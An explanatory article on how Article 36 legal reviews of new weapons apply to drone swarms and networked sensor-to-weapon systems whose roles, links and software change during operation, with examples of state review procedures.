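# Legal review of weapon systems whose functions recombine during operation

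## What does a legal review of a weapon decide?

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of a new weapon, or of a new way of using weapons, before its armed forces take it into service. Approval covers the weapon as the state designed and tested it. But in some systems, such as a drone swarm or a network of sensors and launchers, the parts can swap roles and links during an operation, so the arrangement that strikes a target may be one that the reviewers did not assess.

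The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The review is meant to keep weapons that are always unlawful out of a state's arsenal and to restrict weapons that are unlawful only in some uses. Reviewers mainly apply international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Many armed forces call it the law of armed conflict.

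### The terms of Article 36

Article 36 requires a state that studies or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or "any other rule of international law applicable" to that state. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the drafters left the key terms undefined, and that states and scholars have disagreed about them ever since.

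IHL does not define "weapon". Buchan defines it as an instrument that can carry out an attack, meaning an act of violence against the adversary. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan counts Gospel, an Israeli system that sifts data and proposes buildings and other structures as targets, as a means of warfare, even though human analysts vet its suggestions and officers make the final decision. Software that only helps an aircraft navigate is not a means of warfare. A method of warfare is the general way in which forces use weapons or means, as distinct from one unit's tactics. High-altitude bombing is a method, and Buchan considers attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones to be one too.

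The duty arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any of these. A state that pays a company or a university to research a weapon is already studying it, though a review at that point can be light. The most widely used advice on timing is in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, which Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL. They recommend that a state which makes its own weapons review them at the design stage, again as it builds and tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. This is partly to avoid spending years and money procuring an illegal weapon, and partly because a weapon's characteristics and expected uses can change during development.

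A state that buys its weapons must review them before it commits to the purchase, and it cannot rely on the manufacturer's view of their legality or on another government's. One reason, according to Buchan, is that the buyer may want to use the weapon with a means or method that the seller never considered, and the combination may raise legal questions that neither raised alone. This reason is also relevant to systems assembled from parts.

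A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state, so a second-hand missile qualifies. An existing weapon also becomes new when a modification alters its function, although lawyers dispute how large the change has to be. Lawand and colleagues also recommend that a state re-examine an existing weapon after joining a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand and colleagues follow, limits the review to a weapon's normal or expected use, meaning the use for which the state intends it. Without this limit, the phrase "in some or all circumstances" could make the review endless, because a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A rifle does not fail the review just because someone might shoot a prisoner with it, but poison fails because its use is unlawful in itself. Expected use depends on doctrine, rules of engagement (the orders that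 tell forces when they may use force) and how troops will probably handle the weapon on the battlefield, as well as the purpose stated in the design papers. The same weapon may pass when used in one manner and fail when used in another. If a system rearranges itself, it is unclear whether its expected use includes an arrangement that nobody planned. It might, because the system is meant to rearrange itself, or the arrangement might fall outside expected use, along with the misuses that a reviewer may ignore.

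"Any other rule of international law" covers much more than IHL. Buchan gives the example of an AI system that watches a whole city for threats. IHL permits gathering information, but human rights law protects privacy, and parties to the European Convention on Human Rights are subject to a strict eight-part test for mass surveillance. Reviewers therefore need expertise in more than the law of war. Article 36 requires them to assess only legality, though a government may well also examine whether the weapon works efficiently, is worth its price and is ethical to use.

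### The steps of a review

The Protocol prescribes no procedure, but Buchan describes much the same sequence of steps as Lawand and colleagues. The reviewer first asks whether the duty to review applies, which depends on whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare and whether it is new.

If it is, the reviewer looks for a rule about that kind of weapon. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, blinding lasers and bullets that flatten in the body, among others, and restrict incendiary weapons. The reviewer applies only the treaties that the state has joined and customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Two governments can therefore correctly reach different answers about the same anti-personnel mine if only one has joined the 1997 convention that bans such mines.

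Jevglevskaja observes in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most of states' arsenals has no specific regulation and falls only under general, abstract rules. The reviewer has to work out what those rules mean for the weapon under review.

One general rule, in Article 35 of the Protocol, protects combatants by forbidding weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". States broadly agree that suffering without military purpose breaks the rule, but they differ on how to establish a breach. Many would weigh the expected injury against the military advantage. The evidence is medical, and Lawand and colleagues list the size of the wound, the likely death rate, and whether a reasonably equipped field hospital could treat the victims.

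Another rule protects civilians by prohibiting weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. To apply this rule, the reviewer looks for technical evidence of the targeting mechanism's accuracy and failure rate, the area the weapon covers, and whether its foreseeable effects stay within bounds in time and space. Most of the argument about autonomous and self-rearranging systems concerns this general rule. A further rule protects the natural environment by prohibiting a weapon if severe, long-term and widespread environmental damage is either the purpose of using it or a result that the user should expect.

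Lawand and colleagues add a test, based on the Martens clause, for weapons that no existing rule covers. The clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. They hold that a weapon that in itself contravenes either standard is contrary to the clause. Buchan disagrees, arguing that state practice supports the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States has told other governments that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The disagreement matters for machines that select human targets, because an independent test of humanity could count against them even if they performed accurately.

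Finally, a review may consider national policy. Some governments take into account the law they expect as well as the law in force. The British military manual provides for reviewers to consider likely developments in the law of armed conflict, and a Norwegian directive has a similar provision for rules that may soon bind Norway. Buchan regards this as financial prudence rather than part of the Article 36 duty. If a limit rests only on policy, the government can lift it without breaching the Protocol.

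### Approval, refusal and conditions

A review can end in approval, refusal, or approval with conditions. Article 36 obliges a state only to "determine" whether the weapon is lawful. Lawand and colleagues conclude that a finding of illegality should, as a matter of law, halt development or purchase, because a state may not use an illegal weapon.

Conditional approval is for a weapon that is lawful in some situations and unlawful in others. For example, a munition with a very wide destructive radius may harm only the enemy when fired at an armoured column in open desert, but firing it at a single command post in a town would be hard to reconcile with the rules that protect civilians. Lawand and colleagues recommend that the reviewing authority attach a condition to the approval and that the armed forces write it into the rules of engagement or operating procedures for that weapon. The authority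 can also withhold approval until engineers have changed the weapon. Under Sweden's ordinance on weapons reviews, the reviewing body can press for design changes, a different project, or limits on operational use.

A condition that allows a munition in the desert but not in a town restricts how people use it without changing the munition itself. It works only if the commander knows the condition and can tell whether it is met. A commander can tell fairly easily where a town ends, but may find it much harder to tell which sensor in a network is feeding which launcher.

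### Why autonomous weapons bring the battlefield rules into the review

Three rules of IHL govern the conduct of attacks. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify targets, minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

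Reviewers have traditionally left these rules to commanders because applying them depends on facts that do not exist when the review takes place. Buchan illustrates distinction with a soldier who fires into dense woodland after hearing a rustle. The attack is probably indiscriminate if the soldier fires blindly, but probably not if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence of an ambush planned from that wood. The rifle is the same in both cases, so examining it would not show whether the attack was indiscriminate. Proportionality is even harder to assess during a review, because the value of destroying a bridge, for example, may change from one day to the next.

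Legal review was never completely separate from the battlefield rules. Lawand and colleagues thought those rules were relevant to a review to the extent that a weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects show whether forces could use it lawfully in certain foreseeable situations. The munition with the wide radius is an example. The overlap is much larger with autonomous weapons.

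An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, explains that the system's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or radar reflection, and that it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, a type of military vehicle. The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, as do some loitering munitions (which circle over an area before they strike) and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. A drone that only navigates by itself does not meet it, and neither does software that advises a human who then decides. Such software may still need a review as a means of warfare, as Buchan says Gospel does.

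The person who activates the system does not choose the specific target and will probably not know when or where the strike will come. Yet the ICRC insists that the three rules bind people, who cannot delegate the legal judgement to a machine process. Since nobody intervenes between activation and strike, they must make that judgement before activation, and it must cover every strike the system might make throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC accordingly treats each engagement of a target as an attack that begins at activation. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins and ends, but some judgement in advance seems unavoidable on any view, because there may be no chance to make one after activation.

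A commander's ability to make that judgement depends heavily on the system's design. If the target profile for a troop carrier also fits a civilian lorry, even a careful officer cannot fix that in the field. An officer who knows about the defect can only keep the system away from places with lorries. The same applies to a sensor that performs badly at night. Precautions also depend partly on design, since nobody can call off an attack by a system that cannot be stopped. The ICRC wants designs that let users monitor the operation and deactivate the weapon in time, but it warns that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself discharge the duty to take precautions. During the review, the state can still refuse the system or have its design changed.

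Buchan considers a case of this sort, in which an unmanned vehicle selects targets by pre-programmed criteria and engages them with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the circumstances in which the vehicle can comply with the principle of distinction, but the commanders, not the reviewer, decide on each attack. This method works only if someone has tested the vehicle in the relevant conditions and the vehicle in the field is the same as the one tested.

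To decide whether a weapon could be approved, Lawand and colleagues looked for lawful use in certain foreseeable situations and under certain conditions. The ICRC's position paper appears to require more. To escape the ban on indiscriminate weapons, it says, an autonomous system must be capable of lawful use in all of its normal or expected circumstances. The two standards can be reconciled if the conditions help to define the expected use. For example, if a state forbids using a system in towns and enforces the ban, towns are no longer among its expected circumstances, so it need not be capable of lawful use there. But if nobody can be confident that the conditions will hold, the ICRC's standard is stricter in practice.

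### Who has to carry out reviews

The Protocol binds only its parties. Jevglevskaja counted 174 parties and 22 states outside the treaty, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Several of these have large armed forces, so it matters whether a duty to review weapons exists independently of the treaty.

One route is customary law, but the treaty's wide membership makes custom harder to prove. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few are left whose conduct could show that states feel bound without it, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes answered that very wide participation is itself evidence of custom. Buchan finds this answer weak here because so few parties do what the treaty requires. *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site,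 put the number of countries known to review weapons at fewer than 20. Jevglevskaja found at least 20 that have a review process or have officially said they do. Either figure is a small fraction of the treaty's parties.

The conduct of states outside the Protocol is also weak evidence that customary law requires reviews. The ICRC's factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some of these states have adopted review procedures, but they do not concede a legal duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them obligatory. Buchan also mentions, as support for a customary duty, that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a duty of review. That is a generous reading, because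 the parties reserved the right to reach a later understanding about future improvements in armament, which falls short of a duty on each state to examine its own weapons.

The other route starts from obligations that nobody disputes. Lawand and colleagues reason that states may not use illegal weapons, so a state that takes this seriously has to find out whether its new weapons are illegal. They note that Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) contains the related argument that Article 36 only codifies a customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith. The ICRC also relies on Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for the law.

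Buchan accepts the argument from Article 1, but only as support for a duty to review a weapon before forces field it, not from the first study onwards. The review must cover only IHL, not human rights law or other bodies of law. This argument seems the stronger of the two, since it does not depend on how many states comply. If it is right, a state outside the Protocol that buys a drone swarm must still check the swarm against the ban on indiscriminate weapons before using it, though it may leave the check until late.

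### The ICRC's Guide and its missing update

The Guide by Lawand and colleagues is still the closest thing to a common handbook. It grew out of an expert meeting in 2001 and a commitment by states in 2003 to "rigorous and multidisciplinary review", and government experts from ten countries commented on the drafts. It is not binding. One half covers which weapons to review, against which rules, and on what evidence. The other covers how to organise reviews, from choosing the reviewing authority to keeping records, and draws on the published procedures of only six states.

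The Guide gives no guidance on software, machine learning or autonomy, but a reviewer can stretch some of its provisions to cover them. Data on the "accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism" can include data on recognition software. The Guide also recommends another review when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance, even after procurement, which suits a system that behaves differently in service than in trials. However, the checklist reflects weapons that injure by blast, fragments, burns or chemistry, and it covers wounds in far more detail than computation.

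The ICRC knew that the text of its *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* was ageing. Jevglevskaja, citing a 2016 ICRC post, described an update as under way, and The Strategist reported in July 2019 that it was coming. No updated edition appears to have come out by December 2026. The version the ICRC presents online is still the one that followed the 2001 meeting, and Buchan, writing in 2026, also uses the 2006 text.

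The source for the ICRC's current view of software and autonomy is its position paper, first published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, because a reviewer who cannot anticipate how it will operate cannot judge it. It also calls for a new review whenever the system's functioning changes, for example through machine learning, in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. The paper covers legal review in about a page and does not set out how a reviewer should test for predictability, or how anyone would notice during an operation that the functioning had changed.

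## How can a weapon system's functions recombine during operation?

A collective is a group of craft, sensors, programs or munitions that work together as one system. Its configuration at a given moment consists of the links between its parts and the task each part performs. Recombination is a change in this configuration during operation.

Accounts of drone swarms and networked weapons often do not distinguish between four kinds of change, which differ in speed and in whether a person orders them.

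| Kind of change | What changes | What stays fixed | How fast | Does a human order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role handover | Which craft does which task | The craft, their software and the rules for sharing out tasks | Usually seconds | Rarely; a human sets the mission |
| Relinking | Which sensor feeds which program and which munition | Each component | Seconds if the interfaces exist, years if engineers must build them | Often, by picking from options that software offers |
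| Emergent behaviour | What the group as a whole does | Every part, and possibly every link | As fast as the parts interact | No |
| Learning in service | The software's internal settings, and so its output | The hardware and usually the links | Days or weeks if people retrain it, continuously if it learns on board | Yes for retraining, no for each step of on-board learning |

Only role handover and relinking are recombination in the strict sense. Even when every link and role stays the same, a collective can behave differently because its parts interact in an unforeseen way or because its software has learned. A reviewer who tracked only the configuration would miss these changes.

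### Many drones at once and drones that coordinate

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary published on a Ukrainian military news site, distinguishes swarms from large salvos. Drones in a swarm exchange information in flight and redistribute targets after losses, whereas many drones flying pre-programmed routes are a salvo. Drones can also follow plans synchronised beforehand without exchanging any data, which may look like coordination from the ground. Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) similarly defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination, and describes attacks by many systems without these as "proto-swarms" at most.

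By this test, Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones are salvos. They can involve hundreds of aircraft, but Militarnyi finds no public evidence that the drones redistribute missions among themselves after losses. Some of the decoys that fly with them may relay communications, which would be a step towards coordination. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian air bases with 117 drones on 1 June 2025, succeeded through eighteen months of human planning and did not rely on coordination between drones.

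Each drone in a salvo acts independently of the others, so a reviewer can assess the salvo largely as many copies of one weapon. This is no longer possible once the drones divide tasks among themselves.

### How roles pass from one craft to another

The Ukrainian company Swarmer develops software that coordinates drones from different manufacturers. According to UNITED24 Media, its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, has said that a group can adjust if one drone fails, for instance because its battery runs out. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko says that the drones can exchange targets and that different drones can carry different payloads for different targets. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, cite a newspaper account that if one Turkish Kargu attack drone malfunctions or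 comes under attack, others take its place and carry out its task.

The group needs a procedure for deciding which craft takes over. With a central planner, one computer holds the list of tasks and assigns them to members. Large groups may add layers, with a leader for each subgroup. Verbruggen notes that central planning finds good-enough solutions quickly and produces behaviour that is easier to plan in advance. However, the group is vulnerable to the loss of its leader, and commands spread slowly.

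In an auction, the craft decide among themselves which of them will perform a task. Each craft calculates how well it could perform the task, given its position, remaining power and equipment, and sends the result to the others as a bid. The craft with the best bid takes the task, and if it later fails, the task is auctioned again. Engineers write the bidding rules, but the outcome also depends on where each craft is and which messages get through.

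Craft that follow local rules do not need a list of tasks. Each craft responds only to its neighbours, for example by moving towards an area where it detects no other craft, and these responses together produce the division of labour.

Swarms that coordinate by auction or by local rules have no central leader. Verbruggen finds that such decentralised swarms are easier to enlarge, have no single point of failure and can work with poor communications. But each member acts on local information, and the swarm's behaviour is less predictable than under a central planner. This complicates legal review, because armed forces have good reason to prefer these less predictable designs when enemies jam communications.

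How much a handover matters also depends on the replacement drone. An identical drone does the same job with the same equipment, but in a mixed group the replacement may have a different camera or warhead, so the handover also creates a new path from sensor to munition. The role and the path then change in one step, and the operator may notice only that the mission has continued.

### How sensors and weapons form new chains

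A sensor-to-weapon chain is the path from a sensor through recognition software to a munition. In older weapons, engineers usually fix this path during design. Relinking during operation can connect a sensor on one craft to a munition on another, through software that may run on a third.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) turned this possibility into a general idea about how to build forces, which it called "mosaic warfare" (DARPA, 2017). *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) attributes the comparison behind the name to Tom Burns, who had led the office responsible. Burns likened existing weapons to puzzle pieces, each engineered to fit one place in one picture, whereas mosaic tiles can go into many pictures, and a commander who loses some can substitute others. In his example, an uncrewed vehicle spots a tank and passes on its coordinates,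 and a weapon far behind the front destroys the tank. The US Army could not yet do this in 2018, partly because its systems' interfaces could not carry that kind of information.

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it a "kill chain". A "kill web" is a network that offers many such chains. Dan Patt, Burns's former deputy, proposed separating the functions of sensing, deciding and acting, so that any sensor could connect to any decision-maker and then to any weapon. Patt told Magnuson this would create "thousands upon thousands of connections". The force would be more resilient because it would still have other ways to strike after losing one part. Patt contrasted this with an American programme after the Vietnam War that linked airborne sensors to missiles, where making one system work with another took years of engineering.

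A weapon system's functions can recombine without any new parts. In an interview with C4ISRNet (2017), Patt said that mosaic warfare begins by connecting existing systems "in novel ways", and that the notion of "full development" is almost obsolete because adaptation never ends. This view is hard to reconcile with the review schedule that Lawand and colleagues recommend, which is tied to stages of development.

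In the American programmes, software usually proposes the links and a person chooses among them. DARPA's Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (*ACK*) is a programme for a decision aid that helps commanders select sensors and weapons across the armed services and replace any they lose. The software borrows from online commerce by treating units that need something done as consumers and units with suitable equipment as suppliers, then matching bids with offers. In 2020 the Air Force used it in a live demonstration with aircraft, ships and air defence batteries, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

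In ACK, a supplier can offer an effect on a target without revealing how it will produce that effect, which protects secret capabilities. A commander could then order a strike without knowing which sensor or munition will carry it out. If a weapons review had approved the munition only with certain sensors, someone other than the commander would have to check that the strike met that condition.

Speed also limits how closely a person can examine a new link before ordering it. Kayser and Pletsch describe FIRESTORM, a US Army system that recommends a weapon based on terrain, available weapons and nearby threats. The operator assesses the recommendation and can order the new link within seconds of identifying a threat.

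Links may also cross national borders. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a research question from the US Air Force staff, asks how a coalition could keep "rapidly reconfiguring sensors, deciders, and shooters" when its members have different rules of engagement. The state firing the munition may have reviewed a system that did not include an ally's sensor.

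### How behaviour emerges without any part changing

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that comes from interaction between its parts and is not specified in any one of them. The standard examples are biological, and Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni explain that swarm robotics is inspired by self-organising animals such as social insects, shoaling fish and flocking birds. Engineers often want emergence because it lets simple machines do together what none could do alone. Kayser and Pletsch point out that it also makes the group's actions harder to predict.

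Ukrainian forces' drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. This is a mild, unwanted example of functions recombining during operation. If each drone was sending only what its program required, testing any single drone would have revealed no fault, because the problem was the total traffic.

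A similar effect could be more serious in an attack. Suppose each drone in a group skips any target that another drone has already claimed. The rule works in trials, but over a congested network a claim arrives late and two drones strike the same vehicle. Nobody ordered or programmed a double strike, and both drones followed their programs correctly, but the second explosion may hit people who have come to help the wounded.

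Kayser and Pletsch also warn of error cascades, in which one drone malfunctions and the error spreads to others or to the whole swarm. Engineers can look for the component fault that starts a cascade, but emergent behaviour can occur without any fault, so checking the components more thoroughly may not reveal it.

### How software changes through learning

A machine-learning recognition program relies on statistical patterns in its training examples. Training it on new examples changes its internal settings, so it may then give a different answer for the same image, even though the sensor, the munition and the link between them have not changed.

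Kayser and Pletsch note that such programs can learn from data collected during a conflict, and sometimes learn the wrong thing. One program meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background, because most of its wolf pictures contained snow. A target-recognition program that learned from one winter's fighting could make a similar mistake and perform differently in spring.

A drone's program can learn between missions or during use. Between missions, developers may collect data, retrain the program, test it and install the new version. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, mention in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer can use verified intelligence datasets to improve object recognition. Someone decides to make each change of this kind, and others can examine the resulting version. A program might also adjust its own settings during use, and each drone could then become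 different from the version its makers tested and from the other drones. STM, the Turkish company behind the Kargu, advertises that its swarm can "learn", which could mean either kind of learning.

People also use "learn" more loosely. Defense One writes that sharing data would let a swarm "learn and adapt" to enemy countermeasures. If the swarm only reroutes or reassigns its drones under the same rules, and its programs are identical before and after the mission, it has recombined but has not learned in the sense used here. This matters to a reviewer because the same rules still describe the swarm on later missions unless its software has changed.

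### Systems in service, in trials and planned

In 2025 and 2026, coordinated drones were used in combat on a small scale, while most larger or more varied collectives were still being tested or planned. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away", but drone use in Ukraine has already proved that forecast wrong if small groups count as swarms.

Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's technology to lay mines and then increasingly to strike Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Ukrainska Pravda reported in 2025 that operations typically involved three drones, that some units had launched eight at once and that tests had involved up to 25. Defense One reported that the software had cut the number of people needed for a mission from nine to three. Fink and Westlake put the number of combat missions it had supported between April 2024 and September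 2026 at more than 100,000. That total counts every mission in which the software helped, so it does not measure how often drones reassigned roles. Militarnyi judged in August 2026 that Ukraine's deployments remained tactical and that neither side had achieved coordination at scale.

Accounts differ on the operator's role in these missions. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* says an operator marks an area and the drones then determine among themselves when and how to strike. Fink and Westlake say the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Both accounts can be true if the operator approves a particular target and the software then chooses the moment of release. But if the operator only marks an area and the software finds the targets in it, the group meets the definition of an autonomous weapon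 system. Practice may well vary between units.

A simpler form of group control is also in use at the front. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system that plans routes for a whole group of drones after one operator marks an area on a map. The operator takes manual control of the drones in the final minutes. The ministry describes the system as a way to deliver cargo and says that one battalion's deliveries doubled within a month. Planning routes and showing the drones on a shared screen does not mean that the drones assign roles among themselves.

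The United States has been flying trials with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to accompany fighters. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of them high-level directives in flight (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026). Shield AI says its software flew several of them in formation on 26 October (Comoglio, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, 2026). The aircraft also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). Flying in formation does not by itself show that aircraft can pass tasks to one another.

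The US Army has been testing swarms of small ground vehicles that ride on an armoured vehicle, as Trevithick describes in *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones* (2026). The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. In a more modest Swedish demonstration in January 2025, ten quadcopters flew in formation and relayed video to troops, as Gosselin-Malo reported in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025).

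Other projects are further from service. In September 2026, the US Air Force was still looking for AI-controlled swarms to guard its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks 'rapidly deployable' drone swarms for base security*). In 2025, Swarmer was planning swarms of hundreds and groups that combine aerial drones with armed ground robots.

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is an American project to develop software that lets one operator direct a mixed drone fleet. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, helped launch a prize challenge for it worth up to $100 million. In the announcement by DIU (2026), the general in charge of a partner office asked for software that accepts plain-language orders about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Development was still under way in November and the results were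 not yet public, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A person would order the outcome, and the software could work out the configuration. The general also insisted that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why, which will be harder as the number of possible configurations grows.

### A worked example: six sensors, three programs, four munitions

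A small invented collective shows how quickly that number can grow. It has 6 sensors, 3 recognition programs and 4 types of munition, and any sensor can feed any program, which can direct any munition. If each chain uses a single sensor, the number of possible chains is

6 × 3 × 4 = 72.

Now suppose a program can also combine data from two sensors. Six sensors form 15 different pairs, which together with the 6 single sensors makes 21 possible inputs. The number of chains rises to

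21 × 3 × 4 = 252.

Both figures count one chain at a time, but a collective may run several at once. Let it carry four munitions, one of each type. Each munition independently receives its targeting data from one of the 21 × 3 = 63 combinations of sensor input and program, and two munitions may share the same combination. The number of joint configurations is

63⁴ = 15,752,961,

or about 15.8 million. The joint count matters when chains affect one another. If all four munitions depend on the same faulty sensor, for example, all four may go astray together, which nobody would learn from a list of 252 separate chains. How much testing the larger number calls for depends on how strong such interactions are.

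The kinds of change affect these counts differently. Relinking moves the collective from one configuration to another within the 15.8 million. Replacing a failed sensor drone with an identical one leaves the count unchanged, but adding a seventh sensor raises the number of chains to 336 and joint configurations to about 49.8 million. Retraining one of the three programs adds no links, but it affects a third of the chains and about 80 per cent of the joint configurations, those that use it for at least one munition. The count does not include emergent behaviour, since the same configuration can behave differently depending on the timing of messages between its parts.

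The totals apply only if everything can connect to everything else. In a real system, a program that reads camera images could not interpret radar signals, and engineers could block other links. If each program in the example accepted only two of the sensors, one at a time, there would be 6 combinations of sensor and program, 24 chains and 1,296 joint configurations.

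## How do states carry out weapons reviews?

The Protocol leaves each government to organise its own reviews, so who would examine the 24 or 252 chains in that example depends on the country. No international body oversees the reviews. Buchan notes that a state may set up a standing committee, convene one for a single weapon or give the task to one official. Legally, even a commander in the field could review a weapon with a legal adviser's help. Reviewers must understand the weapon well enough to interpret test results, computer models and medical assessments, but they need not be engineers or doctors. In practice they work closely with specialists.

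Some writers defend states' freedom to design their own review procedures. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2015) cites Justin McClelland's argument that a uniform system would make it harder for a state to fit legal review into its own way of buying weapons. The drawback is that there is no agreed standard for judging whether a particular state's procedure is adequate.

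### The United States

The United States is not a party to the Protocol and bases its reviews on Pentagon directives. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough of the US Army describe the system in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post on the West Point law blog Articles of War that followed a symposium in May 2025. Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, requires the weapons the Pentagon buys to comply with domestic and international law, and requires an authorised attorney to carry out the review.

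The attorney asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the attorney considers restrictions on its use and the armed forces' plan for employing it, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. The attorney therefore applies the rules on conducting attacks mainly at this later stage, when advising on use.

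Army Regulation 27-53 assigns weapons reviews to the National Security Law Division, which acts for the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer. The Judge Advocate General can assign particular systems to other offices. The Army must review a weapon before fielding it, and some later modifications require another review.

McKee and Colclough think this arrangement is too slow for a war like the one in Ukraine. One example from their symposium is an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that targeting software no longer recognises them. The software might then need an update within hours. If each substantial update has to go to one central office, that office becomes a "single point of failure". They suggest letting lawyers in military units carry out preliminary reviews, delegating some categories of review to regional commands, and creating a board that can use AI screening to fast-track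 urgent cases. The complaint about speed is widespread, and Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as familiar that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do.

Buchan's account suggests a difficulty with moving reviews towards the front. Commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, and may be unable to reach the engineers who have it. McKee and Colclough would partly address this by keeping final approval higher up the legal chain as a system matures. But troops might already be using the system on the basis of a preliminary review by the unit's lawyer, who would have had the least technical help.

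Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it meets specific exemptions, according to an official account carried by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. This review is in addition to the lawyers' review, which follows the ordinary directives. The senior review seems to have been rare at first. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

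The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due in early September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

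A new Directive 3000.09 would not by itself abolish the legal review, which rests on the other two directives. Compressed testing would still weaken the review, because the attorney would have less evidence. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a Pentagon policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This could make the review more important, because if a vendor cannot exclude a use by contract, more depends on the government's judgement of what is lawful.

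### Germany, Sweden and other European reviewers

Boulanin's paper sets out the German and Swedish procedures as they stood in 2015. The table compares them with the US Army's.

| | US Army | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | National Security Law Division | A steering group in the defence ministry, led by the ministry's legal directorate | An independent delegation whose members the government chooses |
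| When | Before fielding | As early as possible, in phases if the project is complex | Early in the project |
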